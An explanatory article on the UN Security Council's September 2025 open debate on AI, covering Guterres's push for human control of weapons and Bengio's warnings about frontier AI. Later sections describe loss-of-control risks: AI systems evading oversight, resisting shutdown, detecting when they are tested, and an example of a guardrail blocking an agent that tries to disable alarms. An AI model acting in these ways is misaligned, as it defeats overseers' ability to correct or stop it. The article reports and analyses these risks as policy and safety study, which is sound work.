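# Guterres, Bengio and Choi at the UN Security Council's September 2025 debate on AI

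## The meeting of 24 September 2025 and who briefed it

The UN Charter gives the fifteen-member United Nations Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. On 24 September 2025, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, the Council opened a debate on how artificial intelligence (AI) bears on that responsibility. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, took the chair. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, spoke before any government did. The meeting lasted about seven hours over three days, and the Council adopted no text at the end.

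### What an open debate is

In an open debate, UN members outside the Security Council may also speak, under rule 37 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure. Rule 39 lets the Council hear people who represent no member state, who at this meeting included the president of the European Council and representatives of the Red Cross and Interpol. Speakers invited under either rule have no vote, and neither do briefers, whom the Council invites to inform it before states make their statements.

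Speeches in such a meeting bind nobody. If the Council wants to decide something it has to adopt a resolution, which takes nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Or it can agree a presidential statement, a weaker text that needs the consent of all fifteen. It had used the weaker form on a neighbouring subject a year earlier. As Security Council Report recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Council adopted a Swiss-drafted statement on 21 October 2024 in which it undertook to consider scientific advances more systematically. (Security Council Report is an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.)

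The September meeting was the Council's third formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Britain had convened the first, on 18 July 2023, and the United States the second, on 19 December 2024. Both were public briefings that were not open to the whole UN membership, so the September meeting was the Council's first open debate on AI. Guterres had also addressed the December meeting, where he warned that every delay in setting international guardrails raised the risk for everyone (UN Geneva, 2024). Council members had also held informal discussions, known as Arria-formula meetings, including one on 4 April 2025 that South Korea organised with Greece and France.

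### Why South Korea called it

The Security Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the member holding it often chooses a subject for a signature event. South Korea held the presidency in September 2025 and chose AI. At the end of August, Security Council Report still expected a briefing. By 19 September, when South Korea's ambassador to the UN circulated a concept note (document S/2025/593), the plan was an open debate. Cha (2025), in *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, presented it as the Council's first open debate on AI.

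Cha set out three aims. Leaders were to discuss how states could jointly get the most out of AI at the least risk to peace. States were to describe how they themselves develop and use it, armed forces included. And everyone was to consider what part the Council might play. Four guiding questions followed:

- How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they steer its development to that end?
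- How can the Council help ensure responsible and lawful use, for instance in peace talks, conflict prevention and early warning?
- Which risks of misuse are most urgent, and what can the Council do about them with its existing tools and mandates?
- How can the Council strengthen the work on AI already under way in the UN and elsewhere?

Three of the four assume that the Council has something to contribute, which Russia later disputed. Cha defended the assumption by arguing that some risks that cut across several fields "might fall outside the scope of other United Nations processes", and that the Council could at least draw attention to them.

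South Korea had already hosted the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and co-hosted a separate summit that year on responsible military AI. With the Netherlands, it had also sponsored General Assembly resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI.

Cha asked speakers to keep to three minutes. That is about enough time for a prepared position, and most ministers seem to have brought one, so their statements may not be replies to the briefers. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, however, added a few sentences at the end of hers to respond to Bengio's remarks on transparency and on trust between countries.

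### The three briefers

Guterres, Bengio and Choi briefed the meeting. Cha's note lists all three, as does the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, its press officers' summary of the first day. Their speeches appear consecutively in the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, an outside account, gives the same date and chair.

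Guterres spoke as UN Secretary-General. His first priority was human control over the use of force, meaning that people rather than machines must decide whether to take lethal action.

Bengio spoke by video link. He was a professor at the Université de Montréal, the founder and scientific adviser of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he had recently launched to work on safe AI. He also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts of the evidence on advanced AI. He spoke about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The dangers he named included misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend, and, at the extreme, loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.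 This differs from the concern behind Guterres's "human control", which was about weapons. A state could keep a person in charge of every weapon it fires and still face the danger Bengio described in systems unrelated to weapons.

Bengio has since become co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw's coverage of the panel's preliminary report. The General Assembly had created the 40-expert panel only on 26 August 2025, and Guterres told the Council at the September meeting that he would "soon" call for nominations. The panel is separate from the International AI Safety Report, which also carries Bengio's name.

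Choi was the Dieter Schwarz Foundation Professor of Computer Science at Stanford University and a senior fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered AI. She told the Council that she had grown up in South Korea, and she argued for smaller models, more languages and wider access.

### Which record to trust

The source for quotations is the UN's official verbatim record of the meeting, S/PV.10005. A searchable copy on a third-party site is unreliable because it is missing lines at the page breaks, including Bengio's main passage on loss of control. Someone searching it could conclude that he hardly raised the subject.

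The UN's online transcript does have those lines, but speech-recognition software produced it, and the UN warns on the page that it is not an official record. The worst errors are in names, with Bengio appearing as "Joshua Vencio" and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who spoke for the United States, as "Krachios". Other errors affect the meaning. In Sierra Leone's statement, "asymmetries" appears as "a cemeteries", and in the UN's transcript under the same title for 25 September, Singapore's foreign minister talks of deterrence over "the past eight years", where he almost certainly said eighty. When a delegate spoke a language other than English, the English wording is the interpreter's. The transcript is therefore good evidence that a speaker raised a subject, but poorer evidence for an exact figure or phrase.

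The press summary is much easier to read but far less complete. It covers only the first of the three sittings and is also marked "Not an official record". More seriously, it omits Russia's objection to the Council handling AI at all, though it includes Russia's forecast of AI's contribution to the world economy and its estimate of the jobs AI might take over. It also omits Slovenia's request for regular briefings. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that members disagreed about the Council's role.

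The summary is probably also the source of a misquotation. The press officers open it by attributing to "speakers" the statement that AI is a "double-edged sword", and they quote Guterres in the next sentence. Digital Watch's *UN urges global rules to ensure AI benefits humanity* and SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025) both attribute the phrase to Guterres, but it is not in his briefing. Yemen's vice-president used it later that day, and Belarus's foreign minister used it the day after.

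Another misattribution happened in the chamber itself. Pirc Musar said one must agree with the Secretary-General that AI is both an existential threat and one of the greatest opportunities of the present generation. Guterres had not said that in his briefing, though she may have had another of his speeches in mind. His closest line was that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm", which was about the use of force. This slip matters more than the one about the sword because it was Bengio who warned that afternoon that AI could put humanity as a whole at risk, and a scientist's warning differs from a position taken by the head of the UN.

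### The dispute over the Council's role

Just before the meeting, Security Council Report wrote that Council members broadly agreed on AI's potential benefits and risks but were divided on what the Council should do about them. Russia made the fullest case against a Council role. Its representative said it was "difficult to understand" how such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate to maintain international peace and security. The representative also argued that Western states hold too many of the fifteen seats, and that those wanting to keep their technological lead could use the Council to push rules that suit them on everyone else.

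Russia wanted the work to stay in specialised bodies with a wider membership. It named the new UN mechanism on the security of information technology, the UN Disarmament Commission, and the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. (These weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a definition.) The Russian representative said that these bodies had yet to settle even basic terminology, and that moving the discussion to the Council was therefore at best premature.

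Russia's argument from the mandate is hard to reconcile with the rest of its speech. The representative spoke of AI swaying elections, of its effect on other countries' critical infrastructure, and of an AI race that could, like the arms race, "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". If those claims are right, AI looks like a matter of peace and security. Russia had also allowed the October 2024 statement on science to pass, though it could have blocked it alone.

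The point about membership is stronger. The speakers' list for 25 September in the UN's video archive, *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), has more than forty names, none of whom could have voted on anything the Council adopted. Russia is better protected, because Western states cannot pass a resolution over its veto. Russia also accepted a role for the wider UN in AI. It welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance, both of which the General Assembly had created in resolution 79/325.

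Other countries shared some of Russia's unease. According to the United Nations' transcript of the last sitting, Brazil's representative called the General Assembly "the appropriate forum for international policymaking in this area". Switzerland wanted the Council to examine scientific developments systematically, but without duplicating work done elsewhere. China, also a permanent member, however, called the Council's role "indispensable".

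Pirc Musar of Slovenia, then an elected member, called for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on developments in AI that affect peace and security. She also wanted the Council to take up AI-related risks to civilians, humanitarian aid and UN personnel, and said Slovenia would consider concrete Council action, such as recognising that international law must guide decisions on AI. The request for briefings was modest, since hearing a report commits no government to a rule, but it would have brought AI before the Council regularly. Each of the three formal meetings had taken place because the country holding the presidency that month wanted one. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, speaking from outside the Council, went further and would not rule out a Council role in coordinating the response to an AI-related incident that threatened to set off a conflict.

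The Council did not vote on any of this, and Cha's note had proposed no draft. Speakers were still waiting on the evening of 25 September, so the chair suspended the meeting until ten the next morning, when Türkiye's deputy foreign minister remarked that the debate was "on its third day now". The UN's video archive lists the recording of that last sitting under 25 September, evidently by mistake. After Interpol had spoken and Pakistan had taken the floor a second time to answer another delegation, no speakers remained, and the chair adjourned the meeting with Slovenia's request neither accepted nor rejected.

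## António Guterres: human control of weapons and common rules

Guterres spoke first and covered more ground than either scientist. According to the United Nations' transcript, he began with uses of AI that he wanted to encourage: anticipating food shortages and displacement, clearing mines, and spotting possible outbreaks of violence. He then warned that recent conflicts had become testing grounds for AI-powered targeting, that AI-enabled cyberattacks could destroy critical infrastructure in minutes, and that faked audio and video could trigger diplomatic crises. He also said that large models' consumption of energy, water and minerals was a new source of tension.

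Guterres named no conflict and gave no figures. But Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the debate that the fighting between Pakistan and India in May 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another, the Arms Control Association reports. His claim comes from one of the two belligerents and depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

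### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Before setting out his priorities, Guterres urged governments to nominate "eminent, diverse experts" for the Scientific Panel, give the panel enough resources to work quickly, and take part in the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly had created both bodies a month earlier.

Guterres's request for a panel has gone further than his other requests. He recommended the forty members and the General Assembly appointed them early in 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's (2026) chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The Panel's terms require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the co-chairs are Bengio (Canada) and Ressa (the Philippines). The United States, China and Germany have two members each,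 and 34 other countries have one each.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. According to the panel's website, the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The evidence includes the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, which rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

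The Panel's account of who checks these systems matters more for Guterres's argument. Developers largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess. Some models may also detect when they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to trust. Policymakers therefore face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma", because if they wait for clear proof of harm, it may come too late to act on.

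The Panel also reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Common rules that both countries refused would leave out nearly all of the most advanced AI, even if every other country signed. Citing the UN's trade and development body, the Panel says 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

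The Panel synthesized existing research and ran no new experiments, and its members agreed to the result broadly rather than line by line. Readers can fairly ask how independent the members are. At the launch Guterres called the Panel "fully independent" (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)), and the Panel states in its disclaimer that members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the contents. This rule keeps members from speaking for their employers or governments, but they still have interests of their own. Bengio, for example, runs a non-profit that works on the kind of safeguard the Panel finds lacking. The Panel is also not supposed to prescribe policy, yet it remarks that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres, who had picked its members, "may help". Neither point makes the findings on testing wrong, and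 the Panel gives references for them that anyone can check.

Governments and others use the Global Dialogue to compare practices and discuss cooperation, but it has no power to bind anyone. It opened in New York on 25 September 2025, the day after Guterres's briefing. The first full session was set for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027.

The General Assembly confined both bodies to non-military AI. So neither could do much for the priority that Guterres put first.

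### Human control over the use of force

"Humans must always retain authority over life and death decisions," Guterres told the Council. In the same passage, he said that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm." Judging by UN Geneva's headline, he had used nearly the same words in his December 2024 address to the Council.

Guterres was talking about human control of weapons, and he never mentioned frontier AI. The UN's own news report by Mishra, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, can easily give the opposite impression because it puts the line about the algorithm after a sentence on faked audio and video, with only an ellipsis in between. In the speech, his remarks on the Panel and the Dialogue separate the two, and the line about the algorithm comes directly after the demand for human control over the use of force.

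His most specific request was that states ban lethal autonomous weapons systems "operating without human control" and conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. Such a ban would still allow autonomous weapons under human control. Its scope would therefore depend on what "control" requires, which diplomats in Geneva had already been discussing for years.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. It reaches its conclusions by consensus, so a single government can hold up agreement. Its members accept that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Support has grown for a two-tier scheme, in which states would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully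 and restrict all others.

Bruun and colleagues set out what still divided the group in 2025:

- **The word "lethal".** China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to drop it, since a weapon that only injures people or wrecks property might otherwise fall outside the rules.
- **What the machine does by itself.** India, Japan and Singapore would count only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. Most others considered "identify" superfluous, because selecting a target already involves identifying it, and feared that adding it would narrow the field.
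- **What the law already demands.** Most states backed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan held that humanitarian law implicitly requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance and denied that it is an existing legal duty.

The disagreement over existing law matters most for Guterres's request for a treaty. If Austria is right, a treaty would mostly spell out a rule that already binds every state, but on the American reading it would create a new obligation, which a government could decline if it saw no need for one.

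In September 2025, the month of Guterres's briefing, Brazil told the expert group in Geneva on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations. Even these states did not specify that the result should be binding. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It called on the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus, Burundi and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported the previous year's resolution, and Bruun and colleagues partly attribute its switch to the change of administration.

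States missed the treaty date, but on 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same outcome as a failure, reporting that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

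Both accounts are fair. Drafting rules goes further than listing possible elements of an instrument, which was the experts' task from 2024 to 2026. But the earlier mandate also left open whether the instrument would be binding, so governments have made little progress since 2023 on the point Guterres cared about most.

States that have lost patience could negotiate in the General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, or outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia couldn't block a treaty made that way, but it probably wouldn't sign it, and the United States might not either. These are two of the states whose weapons matter most. So far most governments have preferred to keep negotiating in Geneva.

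### Nuclear decisions

Guterres also asked that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, any decision to use them rest "with humans, not machines". He proposed no deadline or treaty for this. In a June 2025 report, he had urged every nuclear-armed state to agree to the principle. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of this decision.

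Governments can easily agree to this principle, as none is likely to defend letting a machine launch a nuclear strike. It also doesn't cover AI used earlier in the process, for instance to judge whether an attack is under way. A president with only minutes to respond to a machine's warning would still be making the decision, as the principle requires. Guterres came closer to addressing this problem in November 2026, when he warned the Council against building AI into nuclear command, control and communications at all.

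### Rules for the rest of military AI

His second priority was "coherent global regulatory frameworks". He said that AI systems must comply with international law from design to decommissioning, but nearly all the detail concerned military AI. He wanted legal reviews, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a system, as well as human accountability and safeguards against misuse. He also said that AI must never make it easier to acquire prohibited weapons.

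This covers much that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss. Suppose software proposes targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds. The system is arguably not an autonomous weapon, because a person makes every decision, but the officer may be contributing very little to the decision. Governments raised the shrinking time for targeting decisions when Guterres asked for their views.

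The General Assembly had told Guterres to ask for submissions in its resolution 79/239 of December 2024. He received 49, including 31 from states, and they led to the June 2025 report, document A/80/78. A similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn submissions from 73 states. From the difference, Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on military AI more broadly. Many of the states that replied wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. They also saw benefits, including greater precision and better protection of civilians.

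Guterres ended the report by recommending that states work towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, and he repeated this to the Council. On the day it voted on autonomous weapons, the General Assembly also adopted resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, deciding to hold informal exchanges on his report. It planned three days of exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, open to all states and to industry, academia and civil society. Bruun and colleagues see this as a step towards the process he wanted. The step is small because informal exchanges need not produce a text or lead to another meeting.

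Guterres also praised the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. South Korea used the Council meeting to launch a report by the summits' expert commission. Some who replied to Guterres worried that such ventures might fragment the rules and undercut forums where every state has a seat.

### Information in conflicts

The third priority was the integrity of information in conflicts. Guterres wanted governments, platforms, media and civil society to work together to detect and deter AI-generated deception, and he singled out deepfakes aimed at peace processes, humanitarian access and elections. He also asked for transparency throughout an AI system's life, quick and verified attribution of information sources, and safeguards to stop AI systems from spreading disinformation and igniting violence.

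Guterres pointed to the UN's Global Principles for Information Integrity as a foundation, but he set no deadline and asked for no new law or body. It is therefore hard to tell whether anyone has done what he asked. Attribution also looks harder in a war than he allowed, because the parties will dispute who made a recording.

The Scientific Panel's findings support part of his concern. The Panel reports that AI makes persuasive and misleading content easier to produce and target at scale, and that this contributes to a "gradual erosion" of the shared reality on which public trust depends. This harm is slower than the sudden diplomatic crisis Guterres described, and his safeguards against a single deepfake might do little about it.

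His fourth priority was the gap in AI capacity between countries, which was also Choi's subject.

### The American refusal and the case for common rules

According to the Arms Control Association, Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide. He argued that a good future with AI depends on the independence and sovereignty of nations, not on bureaucratic management.

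This only partly answers Guterres, who had not asked for a central authority over AI. The Panel has no power to regulate, and the Dialogue can't make binding decisions. The autonomous weapons ban would bind only states that chose to join it. Still, the United States' votes since then suggest that its objection goes well beyond central control. It was one of the five states that opposed resolution 80/58, which did little more than arrange three days of talks.

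The United States has accepted common principles when it could lead the effort and the principles were not binding. In 2023, under the previous administration, it launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. President Trump prefers to let companies regulate themselves. In September 2026 he had several technology executives sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

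France's delegate told the Council that states must use AI for peace and the common good, according to the United Nations' summary, and cited the Global Partnership on AI, which France had launched with Canada in 2019. France co-sponsored resolution 80/58 and joined the 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons, but it is less strict than some of its allies in that group. Bruun and colleagues cite a paper that France submitted with ten other European states in August 2025 for the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances.

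China's support for common rules is more selective. It had called the Council's role "indispensable" and has promoted its own Global AI Governance Initiative since 2023. But it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution and wanted to keep the word "lethal", so it may accept only narrow rules for its own armed forces.

The practical argument for common rules is clearer in the Panel's report than in the speeches. Countries are passing AI laws that contradict one another, which raises costs for companies, and there is no shared standard for comparing safety evaluations. Some leading developers have held back models that crossed risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. Kratsios's appeal to sovereignty does not address these problems. A country that can't inspect the foreign systems it relies on has little control over them, even if no international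 body tells it what to do.

Guterres said that the world had handled nuclear arms and aviation by agreeing on rules and building institutions. Aviation is the more encouraging example, because airlines can't fly abroad without common standards and every government gains from them. Military AI looks more like nuclear arms, where each side fears that the other will cheat.

### What he told the Council in November 2026

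Guterres returned to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva decision, for an open debate on conflict resolution and new technology. He repeated many of his earlier points. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he said, as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and he warned again about falsehoods and about the demand for energy and minerals. He asked for less on autonomous weapons than in 2025, when he had wanted a treaty concluded within about a year. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he now called on states to launch negotiations urgently.

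He made several demands about civilian AI that were not in the 2025 speech. He wanted states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He wanted the companies building these systems to answer for them, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He spoke of an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, and said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

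The Panel's July findings on company-designed tests also support independent oversight, and Guterres told the Council to use the Panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation. But neither has inspectors or any authority over a company, and in Xinhua's account he did not say who would do the overseeing. Independent oversight of frontier AI is also much closer to what Kratsios had rejected than anything in Guterres's 2025 briefing was.

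The day before, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he had urged states to develop the framework within a year. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that those attending wanted countries to back a joint effort to keep humans in control of frontier AI. This is "control" in Bengio's sense, which was missing from Guterres's 2025 briefing. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before the deadline.

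## Yoshua Bengio: frontier AI and loss of control

Guterres had put weapons first. Bengio, who spoke next, was concerned with the systems that AI companies are building. In the United Nations transcript, he referred to the military only in passing, once as part of the society that AI is changing and once when he warned that a few companies or countries could gain economic, political or military power. He said malicious people might make chemical and biological weapons with AI's help, but he did not mention autonomous weapons.

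### From rising capabilities to loss of control

Bengio began by saying that AI systems had become better at solving tasks and acting on their own faster than experts, including himself, had expected. Companies were also starting to use AI in AI research, which could speed up progress further. If this trend continued, he said, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks "in as little as five years, maybe 10 years".

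Yet scientists do not know how to design AI that will never harm people and will always follow instructions, so on the current path the systems become more powerful without becoming more dependable. Bengio named three resulting risks. Whoever has the best AI could gain a strategic advantage over everyone else (Choi also worried about concentration, mainly because of its effect on science). Malicious users could build weapons, attack computer networks or spread disinformation. And the systems themselves could be misaligned. For this last risk he cited harms that had already happened, including deepfakes and chatbots that had endangered people in mental health crises. Deepfakes fit less well, since a system that makes one is usually doing what its user asked.

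Loss of control is the extreme case of misalignment. Bengio said that if AI capabilities exceed human levels without scientific guarantees of safety, AI could "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", which would put all of humanity at risk.

Bengio made his warning conditional throughout. He said "if", said he had no crystal ball, and asked governments to plan for such outcomes "even if their probability is small". A listener can therefore think the catastrophe unlikely and still accept the argument, much as people insure a house they don't expect to burn down. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn, and Bengio gave no figure for the probability of catastrophe. A government that puts the risk at one in twenty should do far more than one that puts it at one in a million.

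The last step also doesn't follow from the second. Hardly any software is guaranteed never to do harm, and people switch it off when it does. People would lose control irreversibly only if a system got around their attempts to correct it, and Bengio offered the Council no evidence that any system had done so. The limited evidence available in 2025 came from laboratory experiments that he didn't describe.

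### The study he cited on hallucinations

Bengio cited one study to show that AI is not yet trustworthy. He said OpenAI had just concluded that hallucinations, the falsehoods that AI models present as fact, are unavoidable with currently known designs. But in that study, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models".

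A base model has been trained only to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also prove, more generally, that a base model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate when used to sort valid statements from false ones, minus some correction terms that are usually small.

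A finished model, however, can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers only the questions on a fixed list, and otherwise responds "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Real models keep guessing largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help the score. Under one alternative they propose, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. A model that is 80% confident would lose an average of one point by guessing (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1) and nothing by abstaining.

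*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's own summary of the work, shows the effect. On one test of factual questions, the older o4-mini model abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, while giving almost as many right answers (22%, against 24% for o4-mini).

Bengio was not alone in his reading. heise titled its article *OpenAI Paper: Hallucinations apparently unavoidable*, and OpenAI concedes that its latest models still hallucinate. The error does limited damage to his argument, because a model can be wrong about birthdays and still obey every instruction. Developers wanted honest models, but their scoring rewarded bluffing, so they got models that bluff. Bengio could have made better use of the study by citing this as a small, well-documented case of training that produces behaviour nobody asked for, which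 is how misalignment is supposed to arise.

### The International AI Safety Report and the forecasts

Bengio said he had taken the three risks from the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. In the transcript he traces its mandate to a "resolution" by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mandate to the governments at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. The countries and organisations he listed nominate the members of a panel that comments on drafts. The writers keep full discretion over the text. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't necessarily represent the chair's views, so Bengio was giving his own advice in what he went on to ask of governments.

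The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February, has a chapter on loss of control, summarised in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Humans could lose control of AI systems that became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities, but experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Bengio's 2025 briefing conveyed the possibility accurately, but his remark about small probabilities only hinted at the disagreement among experts.

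Bengio gave his range of five to ten years in September 2025, so it runs from 2030 to 2035. The 2026 edition says that by 2030 progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Other forecasts are more specific, but they differ widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median expert answered 2050.

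These groups were asked about different levels of ability. Beating most people at most cognitive tasks is much easier than beating strong professionals in every occupation, so someone could accept both Bengio's dates and the 2050 median. The AI Futures Project uses a harder standard than Bengio's and still expects that AI may meet it sooner. If that group is right, Bengio's range was too late.

### Guardrails, verification and red lines

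Bengio wanted much more research on safe AI, and offered his own project, LawZero, as one example. LawZero is developing a system it calls Scientist AI, which is meant to be safe by design and could also serve as a guardrail on other AI systems. The guardrail would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a set limit.

In an invented example, an AI agent runs the computers of a water company, whose managers have set the limit on the estimated chance of serious harm at 0.1%. The agent proposes turning off the alarms at every pumping station to install an update faster. The guardrail estimates a 2% chance of serious harm and blocks the action. The agent then proposes updating one station at a time with the alarms on. The new estimate is 0.03%, so the guardrail allows the update.

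The scheme depends on accurate estimates, including for kinds of harm that have never occurred. Small risks also add up. If the agent takes 10,000 actions, each with a risk just under the limit, about ten will cause serious harm on average. Developers can also leave the guardrail out, which is one reason Bengio did not think technical work on safety was enough.

He therefore asked for better technical ways to verify that states and companies are keeping their agreements. Countries may not trust each other, he said, so their agreements on AI need to be verifiable, as with nuclear weapons. He referred the Council to a brief on verification by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board and said that work was under way on both software and hardware. Hardware is probably the more promising place to start. Anyone can copy a model without leaving a visible trace, but training a frontier model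 takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But inspectors would need access to sites that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets.

Verification also requires an agreement to verify. Earlier that week, Bengio had joined about 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, in calling for international red lines against unacceptable AI risks. He did not tell the Council where to draw those lines. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is fairly easy to state because it forbids a deliberate act. Losing control of an AI system would be unintended, so a useful rule against it would have to forbid some earlier step, such as training a system that its developers can't show to be safe. Governments would then have to agree on what counts as showing that a system is safe.

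He also said that governments must have "substantial visibility and control" over AI's development instead of letting major decisions be made in private. He called transparency the most important element in protecting the public. He proposed no law or inspectorate, and a government could have agreed with all of this without changing anything, though he was far more specific a year later.

### The American and British replies

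The United States dismissed the premise. According to the United Nations press summary, its representative listed "so-called 'existential risks'", together with social equity and "climate catastrophism", among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. He gave no reason to think that control of advanced AI is assured, but he argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Bengio also feared concentrated power, though he thought the threat came from companies and countries racing ahead without oversight. The American concern would have some merit if regulators adopted a licensing system that only the largest companies could afford to comply with.

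The United States also did not nominate an adviser for the latest International AI Safety Report, the 2026 edition, although twenty-nine countries did, including China. TIME headlined its story "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report", according to the encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report*.

Britain has backed the Report from the start. Its AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat, and its minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition recommending it to world leaders as an essential tool. At the 2025 debate David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that "super-powerful AI" was about to flood people's lives and politics, and that the only way forward was resilience. Bengio's forecast was similar, but he wanted to influence how companies build the technology, whereas resilience means coping with it once it arrives.

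### The evidence in 2025 and the incident of 2026

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The systems they cover date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review roughly shows how good the evidence was when Bengio first addressed the Council. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, judging whether each study measured the right thing and covered it fully, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

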